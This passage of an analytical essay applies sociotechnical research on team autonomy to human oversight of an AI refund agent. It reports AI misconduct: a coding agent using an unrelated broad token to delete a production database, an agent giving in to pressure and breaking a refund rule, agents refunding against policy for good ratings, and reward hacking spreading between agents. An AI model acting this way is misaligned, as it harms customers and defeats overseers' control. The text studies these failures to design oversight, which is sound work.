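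The effect of autonomy did not depend on how much team members relied on each other's work. This is a slight problem for sociotechnical theory. Parker, for example, argues that control should go to groups rather than individuals because modern production makes tasks more interdependent. Interdependence may still be a good reason to choose a group over an individual once a company has decided to give control to shop-floor workers. But the evidence in Ryu and colleagues suggests that a manager deciding whether more autonomy will help should consider how routine the work is more than how interdependent the jobs are.

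### Uncertain work

Researchers on job design call the opposite of routine *production uncertainty*, the degree to which a qualified person meets unexpected problems while doing the job. The definition specifies a qualified person because almost any job is full of surprises for a beginner. In *Production Uncertainty as a Contextual Moderator of Employee Reactions to Job Design*, Wright and Cordery (1999) studied waste water treatment operators. They found that the relationship between operators' control over the job and their job satisfaction and motivation varied with the level of uncertainty.

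The 1986 experiment had shown that satisfaction and motivation are not the same as performance. *The impact of autonomy and task uncertainty on team performance* (Cordery, Morrison and colleagues, 2010) examined performance directly. This field study followed teams at a waste water plant over time and found that they gained more from autonomy when their tasks were uncertain. Similarly, the machine operators on the assembly line had reduced downtime most on the machines with the most faults. The agreement between the two studies is more convincing because the workplaces have little in common.

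Parker's explanation for the pattern is that a supervisor can absorb only so much information. If a job produces few surprises, managers can write rules for it or have a supervisor decide the occasional difficult case. As surprises multiply, the rules can't cover them all, and a supervisor can't learn enough about each one to decide it well. Managers then do better to set goals, check the results, and let the people doing the work decide how to respond.

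The same reasoning limits the case for operator control. Parker accepts that tight rules and a traditional supervisor may perform perfectly well where a company has made its process very simple, with reliable machinery, few product variations and stable conditions.

The refund desk handles both kinds of work. When a customer returns an unworn coat with its receipt within the returns period, a rule settles the matter, and someone in the region who knows the local customers adds very little. But suppose a customer reports that a television arrived with a cracked screen, and the courier insists that the box was undamaged. A reviewer who knows that this courier's depot has had a bad month can judge the claim better than a rule can. Most of the cases the agent refers to a reviewer should be of this second kind, and the evidence for local control is stronger for them than for the ordinary refunds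 the agent pays by itself.

### Were the gains really due to pay or job cuts?

In a 1978 reappraisal of sociotechnical theory, John Kelly went back to its classic cases. Companies had often changed the pay system or cut the number of workers when they set up autonomous groups. Kelly argued that these changes, rather than the autonomy, could account for much of the improvement.

This is a serious objection to the early studies, including the Durham comparison. At the Calico Mills in Ahmedabad, India, employees in one weaving shed devised their own scheme for a group of workers to run a group of looms. Trist reports results that "surpassed expectations", but the company and the workers had also negotiated a progressive payment scheme before the trials began, so nobody can now separate the effects of the two. Beekun's finding that redesigns raised productivity more when they included extra pay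 incentives also fits Kelly's argument.

The objection about pay is weaker against the later evidence. Beekun found larger gains with more autonomous groups. Pay alone could explain this only if the companies that gave the most freedom also happened to pay the most. That is possible, but his results don't imply it. A general pay rise also wouldn't explain why downtime fell most on the machines with the most faults. Extra money might make operators hurry to restart a machine, but they don't learn why it keeps stopping just by being paid more.

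Kelly's argument still gives the retailer a practical reason to introduce changes one at a time. If it gives its regional reviewers more control over refunds and a bonus for accuracy on the same day, and errors fall, it won't know whether it needed both. It could introduce the bonus everywhere first, then give reviewers more control in two of the four regions. Four teams are too few for a proper experiment, but the retailer would learn more from the comparison than it can from most of the classic cases.

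### Pressure from colleagues

James Barker raised a different kind of objection in *Tightening the Iron Cage* (1993), a study of a small American circuit-board manufacturer that had replaced its supervisors with self-managing teams. The team members first agreed on values, such as delivering on time, then gradually turned them into rules that they enforced on each other. They could be stricter about punctuality than the old supervisors had been, because they were with each other all day and a supervisor could only be in one place at a time.

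Barker's finding doesn't show that teams perform badly. Strict teams might perform very well while putting a strain on the people in them. Barker and the machine study looked at different kinds of control, which may be why their findings seem to conflict. The operators studied by Wall and colleagues gained control over a machine and felt less pressure, while Barker's workers gained control over one another. A company could give people control over their machines without giving them much control over one another.

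Peer pressure could also affect how well a team oversees an AI agent, because a group enforces whatever it values. A team that takes pride in never paying a fraudulent claim will soon criticize a careless reviewer. The same pressure falls on a reviewer who stops to check if the team instead takes pride in emptying its queue by five o'clock. The pressure comes from within the team, and a manager comparing the two teams' written procedures would see no difference.

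### Why so few of the groups lasted

Even groups that worked well have tended to disappear. Trist describes a study by his research center at the University of Pennsylvania of one very large organization that had set up 90 work teams over ten years. Only two still existed when the researchers looked. Layoffs in the recession of the mid-1970s broke up some. Another main cause was lack of support from the rest of the organization. When the person who had started a team moved on, the team faded out, even if it had been an economic success.

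Several of the field's early successes ended in similar ways. In the coalfields of the East Midlands, autonomous groups of 20 to 25 miners had been unusually productive on a common day wage. The regional union then negotiated special pay for the men who operated new equipment, and bonuses for other classes of worker followed. The groups lost their unity, and the conventional system returned within a year or two.

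In an American coal mine, an autonomous section did well on productivity and safety, so the company started a second. Experienced men withdrew their bids to join it at the last moment, so some inexperienced recruits got places and the top rate of pay. The miners outside the experiment resented this, the dispute split the union, and the plan to extend the method to the whole mine failed. A retailer that runs a pilot in one region, with better pay and more interesting work for those chosen, could easily create the same resentment in the other three.

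The Calico Mills are the most instructive case, because the group method lasted in the automatic loom sheds, where it began, but not in the non-automatic sheds it spread to. In the non-automatic sheds, it slowly gave way to conventional working. Training lapsed, new middle managers knew little about how the method had started, and senior managers were busy with marketing and diversification. The automatic sheds kept their high performance. Trist doesn't say why the sheds differed. One possible reason is that the workers in the automatic shed had designed the scheme themselves, while the others received it ready-made.

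Trist advocated autonomous groups, so he had a motive to blame their surroundings when they failed. A skeptic could argue that managers would have fought to keep the groups if the gains had been as large as the researchers believed. Trist did have some evidence for his explanation. The leader of the textile union in Ahmedabad told him that other mill owners had rejected the method because they didn't want to share power. Both explanations may be partly right, but the groups' record is poor either way. If an organization gives oversight to its local teams, the arrangement will probably decay unless somebody senior keeps training people for it and explains it to each new manager.

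Success can also change the conditions that made local control easy. The Tavistock researchers found a retail chain whose small shops each had four to six employees with all-round skills, who shared the tasks and worked alongside the manager. When the chain enlarged its shops and sold a wider range of goods, it developed specialized jobs with different ranks and rewards, along with formal controls.

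### What the people nearest the work need

Local control has improved results mainly in uncertain work. For it to succeed, the people nearest the work also need the skill to handle its problems, the information to understand them, the means to act and continuing support from above, and a company can announce that a team is in charge without providing any of these.

*Barriers to the development of self‐organizing teams* shows that a team's official responsibilities can differ from what it does in practice. The study used questionnaires and observation, and found that three teams largely organized their own routine work. Tasks involving the machines were harder to hand over, partly because some were complex and partly because the teams depended on the maintenance group to give them opportunities. Each team was officially responsible for organizing its shifts, but in practice the group coordinator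 did it alone. The teams had a great need to handle their own communication, but nobody had given them that job. The shift system and the workers' skills were barriers.

So the teams had the most control over routine work, where the other research suggests that control helps performance least. Organizations can easily make this mistake because routine tasks are the simplest to delegate. The refund desk would make it if each region decided how to share out the standard returns, while head office handled every question about a strange pattern in the agent's decisions.

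A team can make its own decisions and still use knowledge from outside. Haas (2010), writing about self-managing teams in knowledge-intensive work, argues that autonomy and outside knowledge can offset each other's risks. A team that decides everything for itself may miss what others already know, while relying heavily on outsiders may cost it the ability to think independently. Haas expects the combination to help only with some kinds of knowledge and tasks. A regional reviewer might therefore get warranty advice from a specialist at head office and still decide the refund.

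*Perceived Uncertainty in Self-Managed Service Teams* (de Jong, de Ruyter and colleagues, 2001) studied a Dutch office equipment company, the setting closest to the refund desk. Its service department had about 250 employees in nine regional units, and from December 1996 the company organized its service engineers into self-managed teams. The paper treats uncertainty as the gap between the information a task requires and the information the organization provides. Engineers could be uncertain about what customers would ask for and how to deal with it, or about what counted as good work, for instance when the company wanted them to serve a certain number of customers and also get high satisfaction ratings.

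The engineers' uncertainty depended mainly on the organization around the team, rather than on relations inside it. Those who felt more uncertain were less satisfied and, as a result, more inclined to leave, although a team's commitment to good service softened the effect. De Jong and colleagues measured what employees felt, so their study doesn't show whether customers got better service. But it does identify a problem that local control can't fix. If head office judges a refund reviewer both on cases cleared per hour and on wrong payments caught, the reviewer has to guess which matters more whenever a doubtful claim needs an extra ten minutes. More authority over the agent won't settle that, because only the people who set the targets can decide which comes first.

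## Where do an AI agent's errors begin, and who can correct them there?

Conflicting targets can spoil a reviewer's decisions even when nobody on the reviewer's team chose them. Many of an AI agent's errors also begin outside the team that has to deal with them, which makes it harder to follow Cherns's rule of controlling a variance as near as possible to its origin. At the Hunsfos mill, people could often walk to the origin, such as the screens or the boilers. A wrong refund comes from software, and people in several offices may have contributed to it.

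For an agent, the most useful definition of an error's source is the earliest point at which somebody could have prevented it. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) follows a similar rule and, where the evidence allows, classifies a failure by the stage at which the defect entered rather than the stage at which a user noticed it. The same symptom can have different sources. An agent's request to a tool may fail because the agent made up part of the request, because the outside service was down, or because the service sent back a garbled answer that the agent didn't check.

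Researchers collected 1,196 failure episodes from GitHub, a site where developers publicly discuss software faults. They traced 51.7 percent to the agent's own behavior, 47.5 percent to conditions outside it, and the rest to a mixture of both. The most common type, at 26.3 percent, was the failure of an outside tool or service. These figures cover failures that developers reported, so a retailer can't use them to predict how often its own agent will fail in each way. But a retailer that blames the agent for every failure will probably misidentify the cause of many.

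### One wrong refund, six possible causes

Suppose a customer writes that her $180 headphones never arrived, and the AI agent immediately sends a refund to a PayPal account. She had signed for the parcel and paid by card, so both the refund and its destination are wrong. These errors could have started in at least six places.

The simplest place for an error to begin is the customer's message. She might have invented her story, or falsely added that a clerk had already promised her the money. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) tests agents on a support ticket with a similar comment, in which a customer claims that a staff member has agreed to a full refund and a discount. The clerk would recognize the lie immediately, so the regional team could settle the matter by asking the clerk before it pays.

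The agent may instead have relied on stale data. If the courier's depot uploads its delivery scans a day late, the headphones would have looked lost when the agent checked. A clerk who knows the depot might suspect this and phone to check, but only the courier can upload the scans sooner. Some agents also keep notes on earlier cases, and these notes can mislead them later. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for risks from agents' memories, describes an agent that remembers giving full refunds for lost parcels and then gives them for goods that customers signed for. A regional reviewer could notice the pattern after a few cases but would need the platform team to correct the notes.

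An agent's error may begin with poor instructions from head office. In a test from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the refund policy required the agent to email its supervisor about customers with a doubtful record, but didn't give the supervisor's address. The agent improvised, and its reply to the customer disclosed internal notes about her past refunds. Clear instructions can also be wrong. In another task from the Era by Eon benchmark, the instructions forbid the agent to tell customers that the company has denied a refund, and require it to say that the request is with Finance, although nobody has sent it there. Complaints would reach the regional clerks first, but only whoever wrote the instructions can change them.

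The task itself can push an agent towards bad decisions. The Harvard Gazette (2026) reported that agents running simulated vending-machine businesses engaged in misconduct that included denying customers refunds. TinyFish relays an IBM executive's story about a customer service agent that gave someone a refund, received a good review, and began granting refunds outside the policy to get more good reviews. Satisfaction scores rose, so the monitoring showed nothing wrong. The story is secondhand, but it illustrates why clerks and customers may be the last to complain about some errors. The finance department would see the cost, and whoever set the agent's goal would have to change that goal.

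The remaining error, the PayPal account, could be the fault of the model or of the agent's permissions. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes almost this case. A retailer's rules allowed refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card, and a scripted customer threatened to complain unless the money went to PayPal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send it there, although its instructions contained the rule. When the researchers added a check outside the model, the agent refused and passed the case to a person. The model's supplier can train later versions to resist such pressure better. The retailer's platform team can't retrain the model, but it can prevent the loss whatever the model does by stopping the payment tool from accepting a new account.

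To tell these causes apart, someone has to examine the steps the agent took as well as the refund it paid. *trajectory-judge* (2026) lists eight rules for a retail refund agent, which include verifying the customer, looking up the order, reading the policy for that item and confirming eligibility before moving any money. A reviewer who sees only "$180, refunded" can't tell which of these steps the agent skipped. One practitioner quoted in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) reported that in many failures the output "looks correct but is logically wrong".

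### A variance table for the refund desk

For the refund agent, the nine-step method's table of variance control could look like this:

| Variance | Where it begins | Where it shows | Who sees it first | Who can correct the cause | What they lack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer cites a promise nobody made | Customer's message | A refund that mentions the promise | The clerk concerned | Regional team | A chance to check before the agent pays |
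| Delivery scans arrive late | Courier's depot | Refunds for delivered parcels | Regional clerks | The courier | A reason to hurry |
| The agent treats signed-for goods as lost | Agent's stored notes | Similar wrong refunds over several weeks | Regional reviewer | Platform team | Reports from the regions |
| The refund policy has a gap | Head office's instructions | Odd replies to customers | Regional clerks, through complaints | The policy's author | Examples of the cases it misses |
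| The agent refunds freely to win good ratings | The goal head office set | Refund costs that rise with the ratings | Finance | Whoever set the goal | Costs and ratings side by side |
| The payment tool accepts any account | Agent's permissions | Nowhere, until money goes astray | Finance | Platform team | A list of what the tool allows |
| The agent gives in to a threat to complain | Trained model | Refunds that break a clear rule | Regional reviewer | The model's supplier | The retailer's cases |

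Regional staff are the first people in the company to notice five of the seven variances, but they can correct the cause of only one. Head office can correct four, and outside companies can correct the other two. Another retailer would have different rows and totals, but the mismatch would probably remain because the people who talk to customers rarely write the agent's instructions or control its access.

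The retailer can't retrain a refund-desk model that comes from an outside supplier, but it can check the model's output before the payment system acts on it. The operators at Hunsfos were in a similar position with uneven timber, which they could at best catch on arrival. The regional team also can't make the courier upload its scans sooner, but head office could let the team hold refunds from that depot until the scans arrive.

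### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. On Friday, April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted its production database, the live one its customers depended on. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published an account about 30 hours later, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in the staging environment, a separate area for testing, it found that some credentials didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

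The agent needed an access token to do this, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token gave access to everything in the account. The agent then deleted the volume with one command, in nine seconds and without being asked for confirmation. Crane's backups were in the same volume and seemed to have been deleted too, so he restored a copy that was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping these companies, his customers, reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

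When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence because a language model can produce a plausible account of a mistake whether or not the account is accurate. The command went through even though Crane had configured explicit safety rules for the project and Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive actions, and that is better evidence of what went wrong. Crane concluded that rules in an agent's instructions are only advisory, and that the systems the agent connects to must enforce them.

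Railway's account differs from Crane's on two points. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied that Railway did offer narrower tokens, but admitted that the process for creating one didn't make the right choice obvious. He also reported that Railway had recovered all the data, and Tom's Hardware confirmed that PocketOS got its data back.

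Both sides agree that the deletion took effect immediately. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a program using the company's application programming interface (API) had no such window. In *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread, another customer besides PocketOS asked for help after losing a volume on April 13, and a Railway employee answered that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS incident, Railway (2026) announced on May 1 that it had extended the 48-hour window to the API.

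PocketOS could have prevented the loss by keeping the token off the machine, and Cursor or Anthropic might have prevented it by making the agent less likely to guess. Crane was nearest the work, but he could do nothing once the agent had sent the command. He is an experienced developer, and he told Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, that he was watching from his computer when it happened. Only Railway could add the 48-hour window, which protected every customer at once.

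### Amazon and the Kiro coding tool

In December 2025, a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, went down in mainland China. Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about the cause. According to The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's report, four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage tied to AI coding assistant’s mistake* (2026) adds that Kiro normally needs two people's approval to deploy changes, but that it had inherited its operator's elevated permissions, and a configuration error gave it broader access than intended.

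Amazon attributes the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not to AI. It says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. By its account, the event affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon also calls the newspaper's claim of a second such event "entirely false". It told CRN, in *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, that Kiro requests authorization before it acts.

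The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and Amazon has a commercial reason to blame a setting rather than its own coding tool. Still, the two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because both describe access that was too broad. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but if the newspaper's report is accurate, Kiro chose to delete it. A variance table would list the broad permissions and Kiro's choice in separate rows, because different people correct them.

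Amazon restricted access to production systems by making peer review mandatory. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, the Financial Times later reported that Amazon also required senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes, which Amazon denied. Restricting access is sensible whichever account is right, because a company can tighten permissions in an afternoon but can't be sure of a model's judgment.

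### Where the comparison with mines and machines breaks down

A screener at Hunsfos who saw the test sheets had time to adjust a batch that was still running, while PocketOS had nine seconds. In the 6 minutes a refund reviewer spends on one case, an agent working at that speed would finish 40 actions. People can control an agent that fast only by setting limits beforehand or by delaying the effects of its actions, as Railway did.

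The refund clerk also has less power to correct the agent than the assembly operators had to correct their machines, though the difference is easy to exaggerate. The operators prevented faults without redesigning their machines, and a clerk can likewise learn that the agent gives in when a customer threatens to complain, and watch for such cases. But the clerk can't change that tendency, and some of what the clerk has learned may no longer be true if the supplier replaces the model.

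The most serious difference arises because the four regions share one agent. A *common-cause error* appears in many places at once because they all share the same model, instruction or tool. Suppose an ambiguous sentence in the agent's instructions causes 12 wrong refunds a week, spread evenly over the regions. Each region's reviewer can find at most three, which looks like bad luck. Only someone who sees the cases from all four regions can find all 12 and notice that they have the same cause. But correcting that one sentence fixes the problem in every region, whereas four faulty machines would need four repairs.

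Giving each region its own copy of the agent wouldn't remove the problem if the copies ran on the same model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarizes an argument by Kleinberg and Raghavan that when several institutions use one model, their errors become perfectly correlated, so they lose the benefit of having several decision-makers. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how close agents come to this. On 50 forecasting questions, the correlation between the errors of agents using the same model averaged about 0.68. A standard formula converts such a correlation into the number of independent judges that a group is worth:

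Effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the number of agents and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between their errors. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.68 are equivalent to 10 ÷ 7.12, or about 1.4, independent forecasters. They tended to be right or wrong together, and a market of ten agents was correct 67.6 percent of the time, no better than a single agent, which was correct 70.2 percent of the time. If refund errors were equally correlated, four regional copies would be equivalent to about 1.3 independent judges.

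The true figure could be quite different for refunds than for forecasts. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo (2026) also warns that how correlated models appear depends on how the researcher expects independent models to behave, and on which models and questions are compared. If four agents all approve refunds for unworn coats with receipts, they agree because the cases are easy. The retailer would learn more from comparing their decisions on disputed cases.

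### Errors that spread from agent to agent

Agents can also pick up errors from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. An agent cheated if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer the test expected, which the instructions forbade, instead of honestly submitting correct code or reporting the test.

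Only 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94 percent of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those whose record contained only honest work. Rejecting the cheats did not fully prevent agents from copying them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved just 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated.

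Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the latest code from six neighbors. One agent in each network was told to cheat in every round. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12 percent.

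Cheating doesn't always spread. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, and in a separate test, Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. The evidence is also limited, since all the networks used a single model and all the tasks were programming problems. Still, the experiments show how one team's variance can become another's. Suppose the refund agents in all four regions consult a shared record of settled cases. An agent in the north pays a claim without checking the receipt, and the system marks the case "resolved". Agents in the south may then skip receipts too, and the southern reviewer will find a run of errors that began with a case in another region.

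The northern reviewer could help by reversing the refund, but the bad example would remain in the record, and changing its label may not be enough. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell only from 96 to 68 percent. Warnings worked better when the cheat had not been labeled as accepted. In another experiment, 20 percent of warned agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82 percent when the record already showed it as accepted. So a local reviewer who spots a shortcut early can protect the other regions if the warning reaches their agents before the system approves the case.

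### Errors that depend on local knowledge

The comparison with mines and machines holds best where an error depends on facts that only people near the work have, like the Hunsfos boilerman's private knowledge of his boiler. In one task in the Era by Eon benchmark, two customer accounts look alike and the agent must act on the right one. A clerk who spoke to the customer yesterday may know which account is right. If a customer falsely claims that a clerk promised something, that clerk knows it isn't true, and the clerk who deals with the depot knows its scans run late. The platform team could eventually collect such facts, but by then some would be out of date.

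Correcting such errors locally also carries little risk for the other regions. The southern team can hold refunds from one depot for a day without affecting the north. But rewriting the agent's shared instructions to deal with that depot would change decisions in all four regions, three of which may have no problem with late scans.

### Attempts to update the theory

Calvin Pava, who had objected that office work often has no fixed sequence of steps, proposed analyzing *deliberations* instead of steps (Austrom and Ordowich, 2018, *Calvin Pava*). A deliberation is the thinking and communicating that people do to make an ambiguous issue clearer. It has a topic, participants and a forum, and may include a formal meeting, a chat in a corridor or one person studying data alone. In place of a permanent team, Pava proposed "discretionary coalitions", flexible alliances of people who have different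 priorities but depend on each other to settle the issue.

Pasmore, Winby and colleagues (2018), in *Reflections*, describe deliberations as Pava's answer to where people should control variances in non-routine work. A deliberation suits the PayPal refund better than a team boundary does. The reviewer who found the refund, the engineer who controls the payment tool and the author of the refund policy each know part of the answer, and they have no reason to work together once they have settled it. Agents that do several kinds of work often have no clear owner. James Cook of IBM gave Aquino the example of an agent that explains a parental leave policy, calculates an employee's eligibility, suggests a plan and starts the request. If it gets something wrong, the company needs to know whether human resources, IT, compliance or the owner of the process is responsible.

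Ron Purser and his colleagues later argued that variances in such work are usually barriers to knowledge. In a study of research and development projects, they found four kinds: people lacked a common frame of reference, failed to share what they knew, lacked the knowledge, or failed to use it. Much of the last column of the refund table lists barriers of the second kind. The platform team needs reports that the regions could write, and the policy's author needs examples that the clerks see every day.

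Pava also described a case similar to the refund desk. A fast-growing microcomputer company reorganized its customer support into six regional teams, each of which provided full service to its region and collected data on customers there. After a year, customer satisfaction had improved significantly, and the teams had scored unexpectedly well on measures they had helped to set. The company had also planned a new computer system and introduced some cross-training and extra pay for skills, so the regional structure may explain only part of the improvement. The comparison with the refund desk is also limited because the company's computers didn't issue refunds on their own.

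More recently, Herrmann's *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) argues for "keeping the organization in the loop" as well as the individual user. It derives ten patterns for organizing AI from two case studies, mainly about predictive maintenance, where software forecasts when equipment will need attention. In some patterns, specialists interpret the AI's output together and then adjust their workflows or the rules for improving the system. Herrmann also notes that AI that adapts itself can create variances nobody asked for, some of which may be improvements. The refund table misses this because it treats every departure from policy as a fault, but an agent that keeps refunding a particular kettle against policy may have found a bad batch. Herrmann presents the patterns as possible variations rather than best practices, so they don't establish which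 one catches the most errors.

*An intelligent sociotechnical systems (iSTS) framework* (Xu and Gao, 2024) extends joint optimization from the workplace to four levels: the individual, the organization, the ecosystem of connected organizations, and society. The ecosystem level is the most helpful addition for agents because it includes companies like Railway, whose design decisions affected PocketOS more than anything PocketOS's own staff could do at the time. But the framework comes from a literature review rather than field tests. The retailer could use it to see that its payment supplier belongs in the variance table, but not to decide what to do if the supplier declines to change anything.

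## Which decisions need a central authority?

Head office can correct the causes of four of the seven variances in the refund table, because people there control the agent's instructions, goal, stored notes and permissions. So the retailer already has a central authority over its agent, even if the board never planned one. It is harder to decide how much more power that authority should have, because each argument for central control supports control over something different.

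### Coordinating the regions

Suppose the northern region wants the agent to pay refunds of up to $100 without asking a person, because its couriers lose a lot of parcels. The southern region has more fraud and wants a limit of $60. Each limit suits its own region, but the difference causes problems, since customers tell each other about their refunds and dishonest ones can order through the region with the higher limit. It seems obvious that head office should set both limits.

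Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, built a model in which this is often a mistake. A company has two divisions, and only the manager of each division can observe local conditions there. The first division loses money in two ways:

Loss = (d₁ − θ₁)² + δ(d₁ − d₂)²

Here d₁ and d₂ are the two divisions' decisions, and θ₁ (theta) is the decision that best suits the first division's conditions. The first term is the loss when the first division's decision doesn't suit its conditions. The second is the loss when the two divisions' decisions differ, and δ (delta) measures how much that matters.

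If head office knew the conditions in both regions, it could minimize the total loss by moving the limits towards each other. It would leave them at $100 and $60 if δ were 0, and choose $84 and $76 if δ were 1. As δ grows further, both limits approach $80.

But head office has to ask the managers, who care more about their own regions. The northern manager expects head office to pull her limit down towards the south's, so she has a reason to exaggerate how many parcels go missing. Economists call this kind of message cheap talk, because the sender gives up nothing by sending it and nobody can check it. Head office knows that managers exaggerate, so it discounts what they say. A manager can therefore convey only a rough range, and head office decides without some of the local knowledge.

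The managers could instead set their own limits after talking to each other. They would still exaggerate, but they would do so less the more important coordination is, because they have more to lose from a mismatch and so listen to each other. When head office decides, managers exaggerate more as coordination becomes more important, because head office pays less attention to local conditions.

The model's formulas give the size of the temptation. If each manager cares three times as much about their own division's profits as about the other's, they would like to overstate how unusual their local conditions are by these amounts:

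| Importance of coordination (δ) | When reporting to head office | When talking to the other manager |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 74% |
| 10 | 47% | 53% |

In the model, managers are always more candid with head office than with each other, but the difference almost disappears when coordination matters a great deal. Local decisions can therefore be better even when coordination is very important. They are always better if managers favor their own division only slightly, caring up to about one and a half times as much about it as about the other. They are also better if coordination matters little enough, however biased the managers are. Head office does better when coordination is important and managers strongly favor their own divisions.

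Alonso and colleagues knew of no statistical study that had tested these predictions, but they describe some of the history of General Motors. Before 1918, its division managers had contracts that gave them a share of their own divisions' profits, and the company was little more than a collection of independent firms. In 1923 its president, Alfred Sloan, set up a committee where engineers from the divisions could exchange ideas, without taking any authority away from the division managers.

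Kellogg Insight's *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (2008), a plain-language account of the research, notes that economists used to favor local decisions because communication was expensive. In the model, cheap communication doesn't remove the problem, because managers still have a reason to distort what they report. The retailer therefore can't expect a better dashboard to make central decisions accurate. Tying part of each regional manager's bonus to company-wide refund costs might do more, and would let the regions keep their own limits.

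This model works only for decisions that can differ between regions. A refund limit can differ, but a sentence in the agent's shared instructions has the same wording in every region, so someone must have the final say over it. The model also depends on head office being impartial. A platform team that built the agent may not be, so the retailer shouldn't automatically give that team the final say.

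### Tight coupling and complexity

A more alarming argument for central control comes from the study of industrial accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. His book *Normal Accidents* classifies technologies along two dimensions. In a *linear* system, the parts affect each other in an expected order, while in a *complex* one they can interact in ways that nobody planned. A system is *tightly coupled* if trouble in one part quickly spreads to the next, with no slack in which to catch it. Perrow argues that serious accidents are inevitable, or "normal", in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled.

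The tight coupling of such systems calls for central authority and unquestioning obedience to procedures, because people have no time to work out their own response. But the systems' complexity also requires local discretion, because no central office can foresee every combination of faults or handle all the decisions. An organization that needs both can't fully have either, and Perrow thought no design could resolve this conflict.

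The deletion at PocketOS had both features, since nobody had planned for a web-domain token to reach the database, and the deletion took the agent only nine seconds. The refund agent is less risky because a wrong refund rarely causes another one, but it is more tightly coupled if payments leave instantly than if the retailer holds them overnight.

Researchers who studied *high-reliability organizations*, which do dangerous work with very few accidents, disagreed with Perrow. The early research at Berkeley covered aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power company. The researchers found that the formal hierarchy ran things in ordinary conditions, but during trouble decisions passed to whoever had the relevant expertise, whatever their rank. Afterwards the hierarchy took over again. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists giving authority to the people closest to a danger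 as one of this school's principles, along with redundancy, a strong safety culture, continuous training, learning from near-misses and simulations.

Several items on that list need a strong central authority. A carrier's crew can improvise together because the navy has trained them all in the same procedures. On this view, a central authority can resolve Perrow's dilemma by shaping how people think and what they know beforehand, then leaving the emergency to them.

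It is much less clear that mobile authority explains the good safety records. The researchers chose organizations that had few accidents. To show that mobile authority was the reason, they would also have needed to study organizations that did equally dangerous work, kept authority fixed and had more accidents. Some of their examples may also have avoided Perrow's dilemma rather than solved it. Air traffic controllers, for instance, keep aircraft miles apart, which loosens the coupling. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons and found a series of close calls behind what looked like an excellent record, so a low number of accidents can partly reflect luck.

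Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) argue that Perrow is too pessimistic, that his opponents are too optimistic, and that the debate confuses reliability with safety. Every part of a system can work reliably while the whole is unsafe. Suppose one of the retailer's tools reliably updates a customer's bank details on request, and the agent reliably pays refunds to the account on file. A thief who changes the details collects the next refund. Local expertise wouldn't help much, because a clerk watching either step would see nothing wrong, so someone has to be responsible for how the two steps work together.

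Speed is the bigger problem in applying the high-reliability answer to agents, because authority can't pass to an expert in nine seconds. But if the center builds in a delay or a way to undo the action, as Railway did, Perrow's dilemma becomes much milder and local people can use their judgment. The center makes this design decision, but nobody at head office needs to rule on individual refunds.

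Perrow also argues that extra precautions make a system more complex and can cause new kinds of accidents, which is a reason to keep such safeguards simple. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. If the platform team adds a second AI agent to approve the first one's payments, that agent could fail in more ways than an overnight hold, and a fault in it could stop refunds in every region.

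### Separating the doer from the checker

A regional team under pressure to clear its queue will tend to judge its own decisions leniently, even if everyone on it is honest. Checking an odd refund takes up the reviewer's time today, but a wrong payment won't appear until next month, in somebody else's accounts.

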